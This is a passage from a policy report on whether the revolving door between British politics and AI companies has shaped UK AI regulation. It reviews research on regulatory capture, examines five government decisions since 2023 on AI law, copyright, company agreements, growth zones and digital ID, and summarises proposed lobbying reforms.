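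The Guardian's figures are more useful because they include other groups. Campaigners for children's safety online attended only 75 meetings with ministers in the same two years, while Google alone had more than 100. Technology companies had about three times as much access as groups trying to protect copyright from AI developers.

### Why ministers meet the companies so often

The government told The Guardian that regular contact with technology companies was vital for economic growth and better public services. Kyle met technology firms 28 times in his first six months, about 70% more than his Conservative predecessor, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. He defended the meetings, saying "That's how you deliver value for the public." He wanted the companies to offer the government their best technology at their best price, and thought that dealing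 with firms larger than some countries called for "statecraft".

Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, in the first three months of 2025.

Kyle had a reasonable case for frequent meetings, since a technology secretary who never spoke to the companies building the most advanced AI would regulate and buy it badly. The Conservatives had given a similar reason for meeting Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in May 2023, and a minister said then that officials had also heard from more than 130 organisations while preparing their AI white paper. But that is no reason for child-safety campaigners to get so few meetings, or for the public to learn so little about what the companies asked for. For example, documents later showed that Kyle had offered to "advocate" for Amazon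 with the competition regulator.

Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, complained that the only people with something to say seemed to be "the ones with something to sell". Baroness Jones, then a technology minister, called it "unfair and unfounded" to suggest the government listened only to big companies.

### Why a count of meetings doesn't measure influence

The number of meetings a company has with ministers may be a poor guide to its influence, since a company they already agree with may need very few and one that keeps losing the argument may ask for many. Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel* relays a Financial Times finding that Google had 302 meetings with senior European Commission officials and members of the European Parliament after the June 2024 election, more than any European company. Two environmental groups, WWF and Transport & Environment, had 431 and 410,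 but largely failed to stop the EU from weakening parts of its green policy. They had mostly met green and left-wing members, who were in the minority, while the American companies met people across the political spectrum.

The British counts have a similar weakness, because a private conversation with the prime minister and a seat at a crowded roundtable each count as one meeting. They also exclude Chandra's 16 meetings and Palantir's messages, which may have given the companies a better chance to make their case than a place at Douglas Alexander's breakfast with almost two dozen firms.

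## How hiring a politician could change policy, and what studies have measured

Economists and political scientists have looked for evidence of influence by comparing officials' decisions, lobbyists' incomes and MPs' behaviour, because counting the politicians a company has hired or the meetings it has held can't show whether it changed a decision. Most of this research concerns the United States, and very little concerns AI.

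### Four ways a job could affect a decision

The most familiar way is through access to former colleagues. A former minister asks them for a meeting, gets a quick reply and puts the company's case. If the company is paying for this access, the recruit should be worth most while those colleagues hold power.

A recruit who has just left government may also know which plans ministers are considering and which officials object to them. The company can use this knowledge to word a bid or time an announcement, without the recruit having to speak to anyone in government. The knowledge should lose value as plans change.

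An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it generously while still in office, even if nobody has proposed a deal. Companies that never hire the official may benefit too, because the official doesn't yet know who will make an offer.

Finally, ministers and executives may share an outlook. Wei, Ezell and colleagues call this cultural capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*, and trace it to a common identity, personal relationships and the high status of people who build technology. A minister who admires AI companies might sincerely agree with them and later join one for the same reason, so the job would result from the agreement rather than cause it.

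| Route | When policy would change | What would point to it | What a lobbying ban does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | After the move | The recruit is worth less once old colleagues lose power | Blocks most of it for up to two years |
| Inside knowledge | After the move | The company acts on plans before they are public | Nothing |
| Favours | Before the move | Officials treat possible employers better than other companies | Nothing directly |
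| Shared outlook | At any time, even if nobody moves | Ministers favour the whole industry, whoever hires them later | Nothing |

The lobbying ban therefore deals directly only with access. A separate condition covers privileged information, but outsiders can't easily check whether it is followed. The ban might slightly discourage officials from doing favours for future employers, since a recruit who can't lobby for two years is less valuable and may get a worse offer. The advisers also consider whether a job looks like a reward for a decision, but only after the official has made it.

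### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or government comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler, who set out the theory in 1971, thought this was normal, writing that "regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). AI has three features that the 2026 paper argues make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

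In Stigler's version, established companies want strict rules because rules such as licensing keep out new competitors. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which an industry gets weak rules or none.

Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes bad policies that ministers adopted without industry influence, and good policies that companies lobbied for.

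Both parts are hard to establish for AI. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, including preventing harm, encouraging innovation and protecting rights. Light regulation may look like good policy to someone who mainly wants innovation and like capture to someone who mainly wants to prevent harm. Companies also accuse each other of seeking capture when it suits them, and Wei and colleagues doubt that all of these accusations are sincere.

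Good evidence that a company influenced policy would need a decision that people could judge against an agreed standard, and a comparison showing that the decision would have been different without the company's influence. If a minister meets OpenAI and then adopts a policy OpenAI supports, that is weak evidence, because the minister may have already held that view.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

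*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) came closest to meeting that standard. It studied the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant inventors exclusive rights. Many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that write and file patent applications for inventors. The study linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. The office assigns applications more or less at random within specialist units, so examiners couldn't pick out the strong ones.

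Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The result held after they accounted for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm usually was.

An examiner might innocently grant more patents to a future employer because they think highly of its work, and later join it for the same reason. So the researchers also looked at other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, reasoning that job seekers care a lot about location. Grant rates for those firms were 6.2% to 11% higher. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers called this somewhat stronger evidence of capture, since liking one firm wouldn't explain leniency towards its neighbours.

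Two further checks supported this finding. The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to work next, while those who stayed did not.

The public probably got worse decisions as a result. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important. None of this proves that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that an unspoken understanding, or just a habit of being nice to possible employers, would produce the same figures.

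A lobbying ban would not have changed these decisions, because the examiners made them before they left. Elizabeth David-Barrett saw this risk in Palantir's recruits.

The study is a poor guide to how ministers behave, though. Patent examiners are mostly junior, their supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny, and each examiner handles many similar cases. A minister makes a few large decisions about AI, usually with colleagues, officials and journalists watching. The closest British equivalents to these examiners are probably middle-ranking officials who choose software or assess bids.

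### When the prospect of a job makes officials stricter

An official who wants a job in industry may also have a reason to be tough, because toughness can show skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research that found that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, tend to hire its harsher prosecutors. That result concerns the prosecutors' general record, not how they treated particular defendants. Earlier studies of American bank examiners, which compared states or periods, also found no sign of capture.

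Evidence from credit rating agencies, which are private companies, is mixed. One study found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, but only by about a tenth of the usual spread in ratings. A second study found a similar bias among analysts of heavily indebted companies, but those who moved were more accurate overall.

Whether the prospect of a job makes officials softer or stricter probably depends on what the employer needs. A law firm wants a prosecutor who wins cases. Similarly, a researcher at the AI Security Institute might improve their chances of a job at Anthropic or Google by finding serious flaws in those companies' models, because the companies need people who can do that. A minister seems less likely to improve their prospects at an AI company by regulating it more heavily.

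The prospect of a later industry job may also help governments recruit. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025), a study of Japan, describes these jobs as delayed pay that ministries can use to attract and keep staff. If that is right, we would expect ministries to also try to find jobs for lower-ranking officials whom companies would not otherwise seek out.

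For similar reasons, Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think their findings alone justify a waiting period. The prospect of a law firm job may persuade talented people to join the patent office and work harder there, and they could not tell from their data whether those benefits outweigh the biased decisions. The same trade-off applies to technical staff in Britain, but much less to ministers, since people rarely go into politics to get a job at a technology company.

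### What a contact is worth to a lobbyist

Lobbyists often say that clients pay for their expertise, while critics say clients pay for their contacts. The two are hard to separate because both come from working in government. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separated them by tracking the revenue of American lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress, before and after that politician left office. The departure cut off the lobbyist's contact in power without changing what the lobbyist knew.

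Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when the senator left the Senate, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The drop came within six months and lasted. Their revenue had not already been falling, and the loss was measured relative to lobbyists whose former bosses were from the same party and chamber and still in office. Lobbyists lost a substantial amount if the departing politician had sat on one of the most powerful committees, but there was no clear loss otherwise.

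This is good evidence that clients pay for access. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so clients were also paying for other things, possibly including expertise and other contacts. The Senate result is based on 88 lobbyists. For lobbyists who had worked in the House of Representatives, the average effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

The study measures what clients paid, and a client can pay for access that doesn't change policy. It also leaves out in-house lobbyists, the kind most big AI companies use in Britain, because there was no good way to measure what each brought in.

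If contacts are worth as much in Britain, the timing of some appointments is odd. Rishi Sunak, Liam Booth-Smith and Tom Tugendhat found jobs after the Conservatives had lost power, which is when the American lobbyists' contacts lost their value. The three men may still have known useful civil servants, who stay when the government changes. Matt Clifford and Tom Watson took their jobs while Labour was in office, so access is a better explanation for their appointments.

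### What British studies have found

In *MPs for Sale* (2009), Eggers and Hainmueller tried to measure how much money a seat in Parliament was worth. They compared the estates of 165 politicians who had won a seat with those of 262 who had come within 10,000 votes of winning one. All 427 had first stood between 1950 and 1970 and had since died. The researchers matched winners with losers of similar age, education and occupation, and separately compared narrow winners with narrow losers.

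Eggers and Hainmueller found that serving in Parliament almost doubled the wealth of Conservative MPs. The median Conservative candidate who won a seat left about £483,000 at death, in 2007 prices, compared with about £251,000 for the median Conservative who lost. Labour MPs had no measurable gain. Winning a seat also more than tripled a Conservative's chance of becoming a director of a company listed on the stock exchange, and the researchers calculated that these directorships could explain much of the extra wealth. They thought Labour MPs missed out largely because trade unions funded the party and expected loyalty in return.

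The comparison of narrow winners and losers is fairly convincing evidence that being an MP caused the difference. But a larger estate doesn't show that anyone changed a vote or a policy. Most of these politicians also began their careers well before 1975, when MPs first had to declare outside interests. An AI company hiring an MP today has to expect journalists to read about it within weeks.

*Politicians' Private Sector Jobs and Parliamentary Behavior* (Weschle, 2024) examines what MPs did in Parliament while they had outside jobs. It combines the register of interests from 2010 to 2016 with more than 1,700 votes and 270,000 written questions to ministers. It compares each MP's behaviour with and without an outside job, so busy or business-minded MPs being more likely to have one can't explain the results.

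Conservative MPs asked about 60% more written questions while they had an outside job. The increase was larger for departments that spend more on contracts, and the MPs asked more about departments' internal policy. Their votes hardly changed, nor did Labour MPs' behaviour. Ganly, Lehner and colleagues (2025), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis and got the same results. The results also held when they varied the method. They estimated that Conservative rebellions increased by 0.2%.

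Weschle found it reassuring that second jobs don't change which bills become law, but called the extra questions "clearly problematic". The questions suggest that serving MPs can be useful to an employer as a source of information. Few people notice an extra written question, while a rebellion is obvious to an MP's colleagues and whips. Competitors can also read the government's published answers, but the employer may benefit from having an MP who can ask exactly what it wants to know.

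MPs had already started asking more questions in the year before they took a job. Weschle traced this early rise to a few industries and types of job in which MPs often already had ties to the employer. The MPs may have been helping a company they hoped to join, or they may have become interested in an industry and then gone to work in it. The Conservatives were in government for almost the whole period studied, so the pattern may not hold for Sunak and Tugendhat, who now sit in opposition.

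*Life after Whitehall*, another British study, traces the first jobs after government of 521 special advisers who served between 1997 and 2017. The vast majority went into corporate lobbying and policy advocacy, and public service was the least popular choice. Booth-Smith's move to an external affairs job was therefore normal for a former adviser, although Anthropic was a less common employer.

Transparency International UK (2023) counted 604 jobs that 217 former ministers, advisers and senior officials took between January 2017 and June 2022. Of these jobs, 177 (29%) overlapped with the person's old policy area. The campaign group rightly saw this as a risk, but people also tend to look for work in subjects they know about.

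*The revolving door in UK government departments* (Andrews and Beynon, 2024) compared departments between 2015 and 2018. Senior civil servants were more likely to take potentially controversial corporate jobs if they came from prestigious, well-paid departments that kept most of their work in-house. Such moves were rarer from departments that paid less, left more work to separate agencies and spent little on big capital projects. These findings could help the government decide which departments to check most closely. But neither this study nor the two counts examined whether the prospect of a job had changed anyone's decisions.

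### Research on AI companies

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI companies and capture. The researchers listed 27 "capture mechanisms", from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles.

They found 249 examples. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and breaches or disputed readings of the law. Ten examples, or 4%, involved the revolving door, with six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, all British or American, an official also had a stake in a company while in public office.

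Members of the team's discussion group had shared 25 of the articles because they seemed relevant to capture, and six of those mentioned the revolving door. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and only four of those mentioned it. The Reuters figure is a better guide to how often news about AI regulation mentions the revolving door, but neither figure measures how often politicians join AI companies.

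The coding was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on no mechanisms for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped examples they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable method, but another team might well have reached a different total.

Of the 75 Reuters articles, 64 contained at least one mechanism. The mechanisms include companies complaining about unfair rules and governments repeating the industry's arguments. Wei and colleagues define these as possible means of capture, not capture itself, so a company's complaint about a law would have counted even if it was ignored.

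Birhane and colleagues say their study describes tactics and can't show whether any of them changed regulation. Zeerak Talat, the Edinburgh author, told Holyrood that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence, but thought the attempts hinted at that loss.

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* is less accurate. It dates all 100 articles to the summits and negotiations, but the team chose only the Reuters articles by those dates. It also defines "narrative capture" as attempts to influence officials' decisions, but the paper uses that definition for a different category, direct influence on policy. Holyrood's report repeats both mistakes.

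In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. They were more afraid of weak regulation than of strict rules designed to keep out competitors.

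In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, meaning that companies help decide which problems politicians discuss and in what terms. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Some experts thought the revolving door wasn't yet a major issue, but others expected it to become one once governments had passed AI laws, because companies would want to hire the people who had written them.

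Two of the experts interviewed independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had been critical of the technology industry. According to Wei and colleagues, he co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted it from some requirements. This is a clearer example of a former minister promoting an AI company's interests than any case on The National's list. But it doesn't show that his lobbying affected the final law, and he may have changed his mind about regulation for other reasons.

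Another expert described how a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the US Senate, left for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The extra seat might have been due to the aide's contacts, or to Microsoft's size and its partnership with OpenAI.

A former congressional staffer said of academics that companies can support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" and don't have to pay anyone to change their mind. The same may be true of politicians, and Larry Ellison's funding of Tony Blair's institute may be an example. If so, an investigation that looked only for changes of position would find nothing, even if the money had made Blair's existing views much more influential.

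The interviews took place when AI policy was much less developed than it is now, and people who study an industry's influence may be more inclined to worry about it. The interviews can help identify how influence might work, but they can't show how much of it there is.

### How much of this applies to AI companies in Britain

No study appears to have measured whether hiring a politician helped an AI company get a decision it wanted from the British government. Research from elsewhere makes some suspicions more plausible than others. The strongest research is about the decisions officials make before they leave their jobs and the value of their contacts afterwards.

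Officials who deal with AI companies could be more tempted to do favours for a possible employer than patent examiners are. After two years, an examiner earned about $75,000 to $104,000, and one with the right qualifications could start at a law firm on up to $160,000. An AI company can offer a much larger rise, often with shares that may multiply in value. But a British official would usually have less freedom to do favours than an examiner, because several people normally assess a large contract.

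Contacts might be worth either more or less in Britain than in Washington. A minister can often make a decision that a senator could only vote on, so one good contact may be enough. But ministers change jobs often, so someone hired for their friendship with a particular minister could become much less useful after a reshuffle.

Researchers could adapt the patent study to British contracts. When several officials score the same bids, a researcher could check whether an official who later joined a bidder had scored its bid higher than their colleagues did. Palantir would be an obvious place to start because it has hired so many people from the departments it sells to, but the check should also cover Microsoft, Google and the other large suppliers. Departments would have to release the individual scores, which they normally keep confidential.

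A similar test would not work for AI regulation, because the government has made too few big decisions about it for statistics to be much help. Researchers would have to examine each decision, compare what each company asked for with what ministers did, and look for other reasons ministers might have had.

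## UK decisions on AI since 2023 compared with what the companies wanted

Alex Sobel worried that technology companies were hiring former leaders to weaken regulation. Five government decisions since 2023 are a rough test of this. The companies have so far avoided a general law on the most advanced AI, which fits his worry, but plans for it had stalled before most of the politicians on The National's list took their jobs. Ministers also withdrew their support for a copyright change meant to help AI companies, and scrapped a digital ID scheme that Tony Blair's institute had lobbied for.

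| Decision | What the companies or Blair's institute wanted | What ministers did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI legislation | Voluntary testing, and possibly no new law | Promised a law in 2024, then dropped it | No general law, but a narrow clause in a cyber security bill |
| Copyright | Freedom to train AI on other people's work | Proposed an exemption in December 2024 and stopped favouring it by March 2026 | Law unchanged |
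| Company agreements | Closer ties with government and more sales to it | Signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir in 2025 | No sign of a reversal |
| AI Growth Zones | Faster planning and help with energy | Announced the policy in January 2025 | At least five zones |
| Digital ID | A national scheme | Announced one in September 2025 | Scrapped in July 2026 |

### The promised law on the most advanced AI

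Rishi Sunak's government chose not to legislate, and its 2023 white paper left AI to about 90 existing regulators, as Gina Neff notes in the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025). Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the government's safety institute test their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. The promise was voluntary, so a company could go back on it without breaking any law.

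Sunak later took jobs at two of those four companies, and Liam Booth-Smith joined one of them. The jobs came about two years after the decision, so they could have influenced it only if Sunak or Booth-Smith was already hoping for such a job, and there is no evidence that either was. Most governments outside the EU and China were also avoiding binding rules at the time, and Sunak's career prospects can't explain their choices.

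Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, was vaguer. A draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of the year, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had said Labour would require the leading companies to release their safety data (PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*). No bill had appeared by December 2025, when Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there wouldn't be one (Influence's *December AI policy update*, 2025).

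Neither Booth-Smith nor Sunak can have caused the first delay, because the draft had missed its deadline months before Booth-Smith joined Anthropic in mid-2025, and Sunak started his two jobs later. Both had started by the time Kendall spoke, but they were banned from lobbying and would have been appealing to a government whose party had just defeated theirs. George Osborne was under no lobbying ban, but he did not start at OpenAI until January 2026.

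It is also hard to establish what the companies asked for. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, said AI companies were lobbying governments to stall regulation. That may well be true, but Miotti named no company in the article, the article cites no document, and the published descriptions of ministers' meetings are too short to confirm or refute the claim.

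#### Under Burnham

Sobel introduced his own bill in September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would ban "superintelligence", which it defines as AI that could seriously damage national security by getting around human authorities. The government refused to support the bill but said it was exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

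Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position, because developers who train on unlicensed work risk a lawsuit but do not face a ban (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

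Within weeks, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, pointed out that the accompanying announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Accounts of its reach differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent, and complains that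 reporting near misses would remain voluntary for companies.

The Commons business committee's conclusions fit Miller's narrower reading better. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) said Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including no legal power to test a model before release, require companies to report incidents or halt a dangerous system. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the peer Lionel Tarassenko had sought to give the AI Security Institute legal powers by amending the cyber bill.

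#### The fear of losing access

In early December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it forced companies to accept independent testing. He said having "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having all the companies and no regulation (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

This is a serious argument, because the institute's access depends on goodwill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. But goodwill is not a dependable source of access. When the government announced in October that the institute was testing the latest models, it said this followed work with developers and the US government (WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). ITPro reported that the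 institute had "once again" received early access, so access had apparently been interrupted, although no British law had provoked it.

Smith cites research which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU's AI Act may partly explain the difference. But Britain had delays without an equivalent law, so a British testing law might add fewer delays than ministers fear.

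If Reynolds's stated reason is the real one, the companies' strongest advantage is their technology. A company that can withhold its best model has influence over ministers whether or not it employs a former prime minister.

### Copyright and AI training

In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. This would have changed the law substantially in the developers' favour. Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?* says developers still feared that many owners would opt out, leaving Britain with tighter rules than other countries. Musicians, writers and other creators campaigned against the proposal, and only 3% of the more than 10,000 people who answered the consultation supported it.

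People close to Kyle were already saying anonymously in May 2025 that the opt-out was just one of several options. Kendall confirmed the retreat on 18 March 2026, when she said the government "no longer has a preferred option" (Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, 2026). The government also ruled out a broad exemption without an opt-out, which would probably have suited developers best, but left open narrower exemptions, such as one for research.

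The creators did not get everything they wanted either. In 2025 the House of Lords tried to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government's side defeated the attempt and offered a report instead, according to Mondaq's *Unfinished Works*. In August 2026 the government replied to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, promising only to look at "best practice" on disclosure. By October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, was asking which minister was in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

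The existing law also restricts American companies less than it may seem, because they can train their models abroad. Getty Images, which sued the British company Stability AI, dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. Getty lost most of the rest of its copyright case in the High Court in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. Mondaq's *UK Government Consultation On Copyright And Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports complaints from the AI industry that continued uncertainty will help developers in other countries overtake those in Britain.

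The timing of the ties gives Sobel's theory little support here. Lord Stockwood, the investment minister with shares in Perplexity, joined the government nine months after it made the proposal, and it dropped its preference while he was in office. Sunak, Booth-Smith and Osborne were all working for AI companies by then too. Their jobs did not prevent the change, although only Osborne was free to lobby. The developers also faced more opposition from well-known people with supporters in the Lords than they did over data centres.

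### Agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir

The government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Such a memorandum sets out how the two sides intend to work together and normally doesn't commit either side to buy anything. It can still help a company sell to the public sector, because officials get to know its staff and products.

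The Guardian's *From Nvidia to OpenAI, Silicon Valley Woos Westminster* notes that Anthropic hired Booth-Smith after signing its agreement. OpenAI announced Osborne's appointment five months after signing its own. The Guardian lists Britain among ten countries that already had arrangements with OpenAI when the company hired Osborne. The agreements may have led to the hires, since a company with a new government relationship to manage has more use for someone who understands government.

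Matt Clifford was Starmer's AI adviser when the government signed both memorandums, and he joined Anthropic in September 2026. The conditions on his adviser's post kept him out of procurement decisions, but they may not have covered the memorandums, which are not purchases. Nothing public shows that he worked on the Anthropic agreement or was considering a job at the company at the time. The government could settle whether he worked on the agreement by publishing who negotiated it.

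Palantir made at least one important hire before it signed a strategic partnership with the Ministry of Defence in September 2025. Laurence Lee, a former senior defence official, joined the company in 2024. Palantir also hosted Starmer at its Washington office in February 2025. But the company already had a large defence business in Britain, and there is no public evidence that Lee helped arrange the partnership. The case also concerns sales to government, whereas Sobel was worried about regulation.

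### AI Growth Zones

Data centre companies wanted planning permission and electricity, both slow to obtain in Britain. Ministers adopted AI growth zones in January 2025 as part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and Andy Burnham does not appear to have reversed the policy. Of the five decisions, this one most clearly benefited the industry and most closely involved people with ties to it. Clifford, who had many investments in technology companies, wrote the plan. Tom Westgarth worked on it at the technology department while Blair's institute paid his salary.

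Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, addressed a cabinet meeting in November 2024. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, gave Dunn a rare on-the-record account of it. He said ministers had spent a couple of months discovering how hard their jobs were, and that the presentations convinced them AI was "the way out of this problem". A company with this kind of access can make its case to ministers without hiring a former one.

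Most of Dunn's other sources are anonymous. One government adviser said they had been "reasonably confident that we would get a good outcome" from the June 2025 Spending Review, which gave £2bn to AI through the action plan. Dunn takes "we" to mean a group of AI supporters inside government, backed by lobbyists and think tanks. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on one anonymous remark and does not show that any company chose where the money went.

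The data centre company Nscale hired Imran Shafi from the technology department five months after the plan came out. It later put Nick Clegg, who had left government about a decade before the plan, on its board. Shafi's case is closer to those in the American patent study because he held a relevant official post shortly before he joined Nscale, but no evidence has emerged that he favoured the company.

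### Digital ID

Digital ID was the Tony Blair Institute's most visible success. The Guardian described its lobbying for the scheme as successful after Starmer announced in September 2025 that everyone would need a digital ID to work in Britain. More than 2.9 million people signed a petition against it, and in January 2026 the government made it voluntary (CoinGeek's *UK's new prime minister scraps plan for digital ID*). Burnham's office said in July, just before he became prime minister, that he would drop it and spend the money on priorities such as the cost of living. According to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham drops digital ID scheme to prioritise cost of living*, the official forecaster had put the cost at about £1.8bn over three years.

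Blair's government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006, and Larry Ellison's foundation only began funding the institute on a large scale in 2021. Ellison's money therefore did not give Blair the idea of identity cards, though it may have paid for a stronger campaign.

Kirsty Innes, who had worked for the institute, became Kendall's special adviser the month Starmer announced the scheme. She probably arrived too late to shape the decision from inside the department, but she could have influenced it earlier through her work at Labour Together. Starmer also had his own political reason for the ID, which he presented as a way to stop illegal migrants from working. Whatever influence the institute had under Starmer ended when the prime minister changed. When Starmer announced the scheme, Burnham had warned that it could take up a huge amount of time and come to nothing.

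### Other reasons ministers might have had

The government's desire for growth explains the Growth Zones and the company agreements at least as well as the hires do. In March 2026 Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, set out three "big choices" in her plan for growth, one of which was to adopt AI faster than any other major economy, according to Dunn. Companies can also build data centres elsewhere, so ministers compete with other countries for their investment. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced billions of pounds of investment in Britain at a London party in September 2025, Starmer came on stage and thanked him for his "confidence in what we are doing".

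Pressure from the United States could plausibly explain the missing AI bill, but there is little direct evidence for this. The New Statesman wrote in June 2025 that Starmer and Kyle seemed to be copying the American approach. thesolai's *UK AI bill on ice* (2026), a blog post that seems to recycle older reporting, attributes the delay to relations with Washington and quotes unnamed government sources who said the bill was "properly in the background". No minister appears to have said publicly that the Americans asked Britain to drop the bill.

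*'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) reported in May that the White House had dropped its light-touch approach and was exploring standards for AI. That should have eased any fear among ministers that legislating would annoy Washington, but Donald Trump was still dismissing the need for guardrails in September. Reynolds's worry about access would also apply whatever the White House thought of regulation.

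Some ministers supported AI because they believed in it. Starmer told the cabinet in November 2024 that they should be optimistic about it. Burnham seems to have changed his mind for reasons unrelated to anyone's job. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI was a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office. An AI-assisted cyberattack then hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute warned in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

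On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027 (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Two days before the hearing he had spoken to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. So access to the prime minister doesn't always go with a softer line on AI, and Amodei had himself called for companies to slow down. Burnham's principles include independent checks on AI development, but they would bind companies only if governments put them into law.

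## Proposed reforms to lobbying and jobs after office

In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, the standards body the government created in October 2025, proposed a public register of everyone who lobbies the government. The register would affect AI companies a great deal, because they mostly lobby through their own staff, who don't currently have to register. The commission was more cautious about jobs after office. Its proposals would not have stopped Rishi Sunak, George Osborne or Matt Clifford from joining AI companies, though the public would have learned more about Osborne's and Clifford's dealings with government. By late November the government had not responded to the proposals.

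Keir Starmer asked for the review on 11 March, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government* (2026). He was under pressure over Peter Mandelson, the Labour peer he had sacked as ambassador to Washington because of Mandelson's links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Documents about the appointment had also raised questions about Mandelson's lobbying work. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026) summarises a letter to MPs in which the commission's chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote that ministers needed to act immediately on lobbying. He thought the rules on jobs needed modernising, but that the principles behind financial disclosure were adequate.

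### What the commission proposed

| Proposal | Gap it would close | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A register of all lobbying, including in-house | Only some consultant lobbyists have to register | A new Act |
| Registration of contacts with special advisers, directors and outside advisers | The register covers only contacts with ministers and permanent secretaries | A new Act |
| Publication of all special advisers' meetings | They declare only meetings with the media | A decision by ministers |
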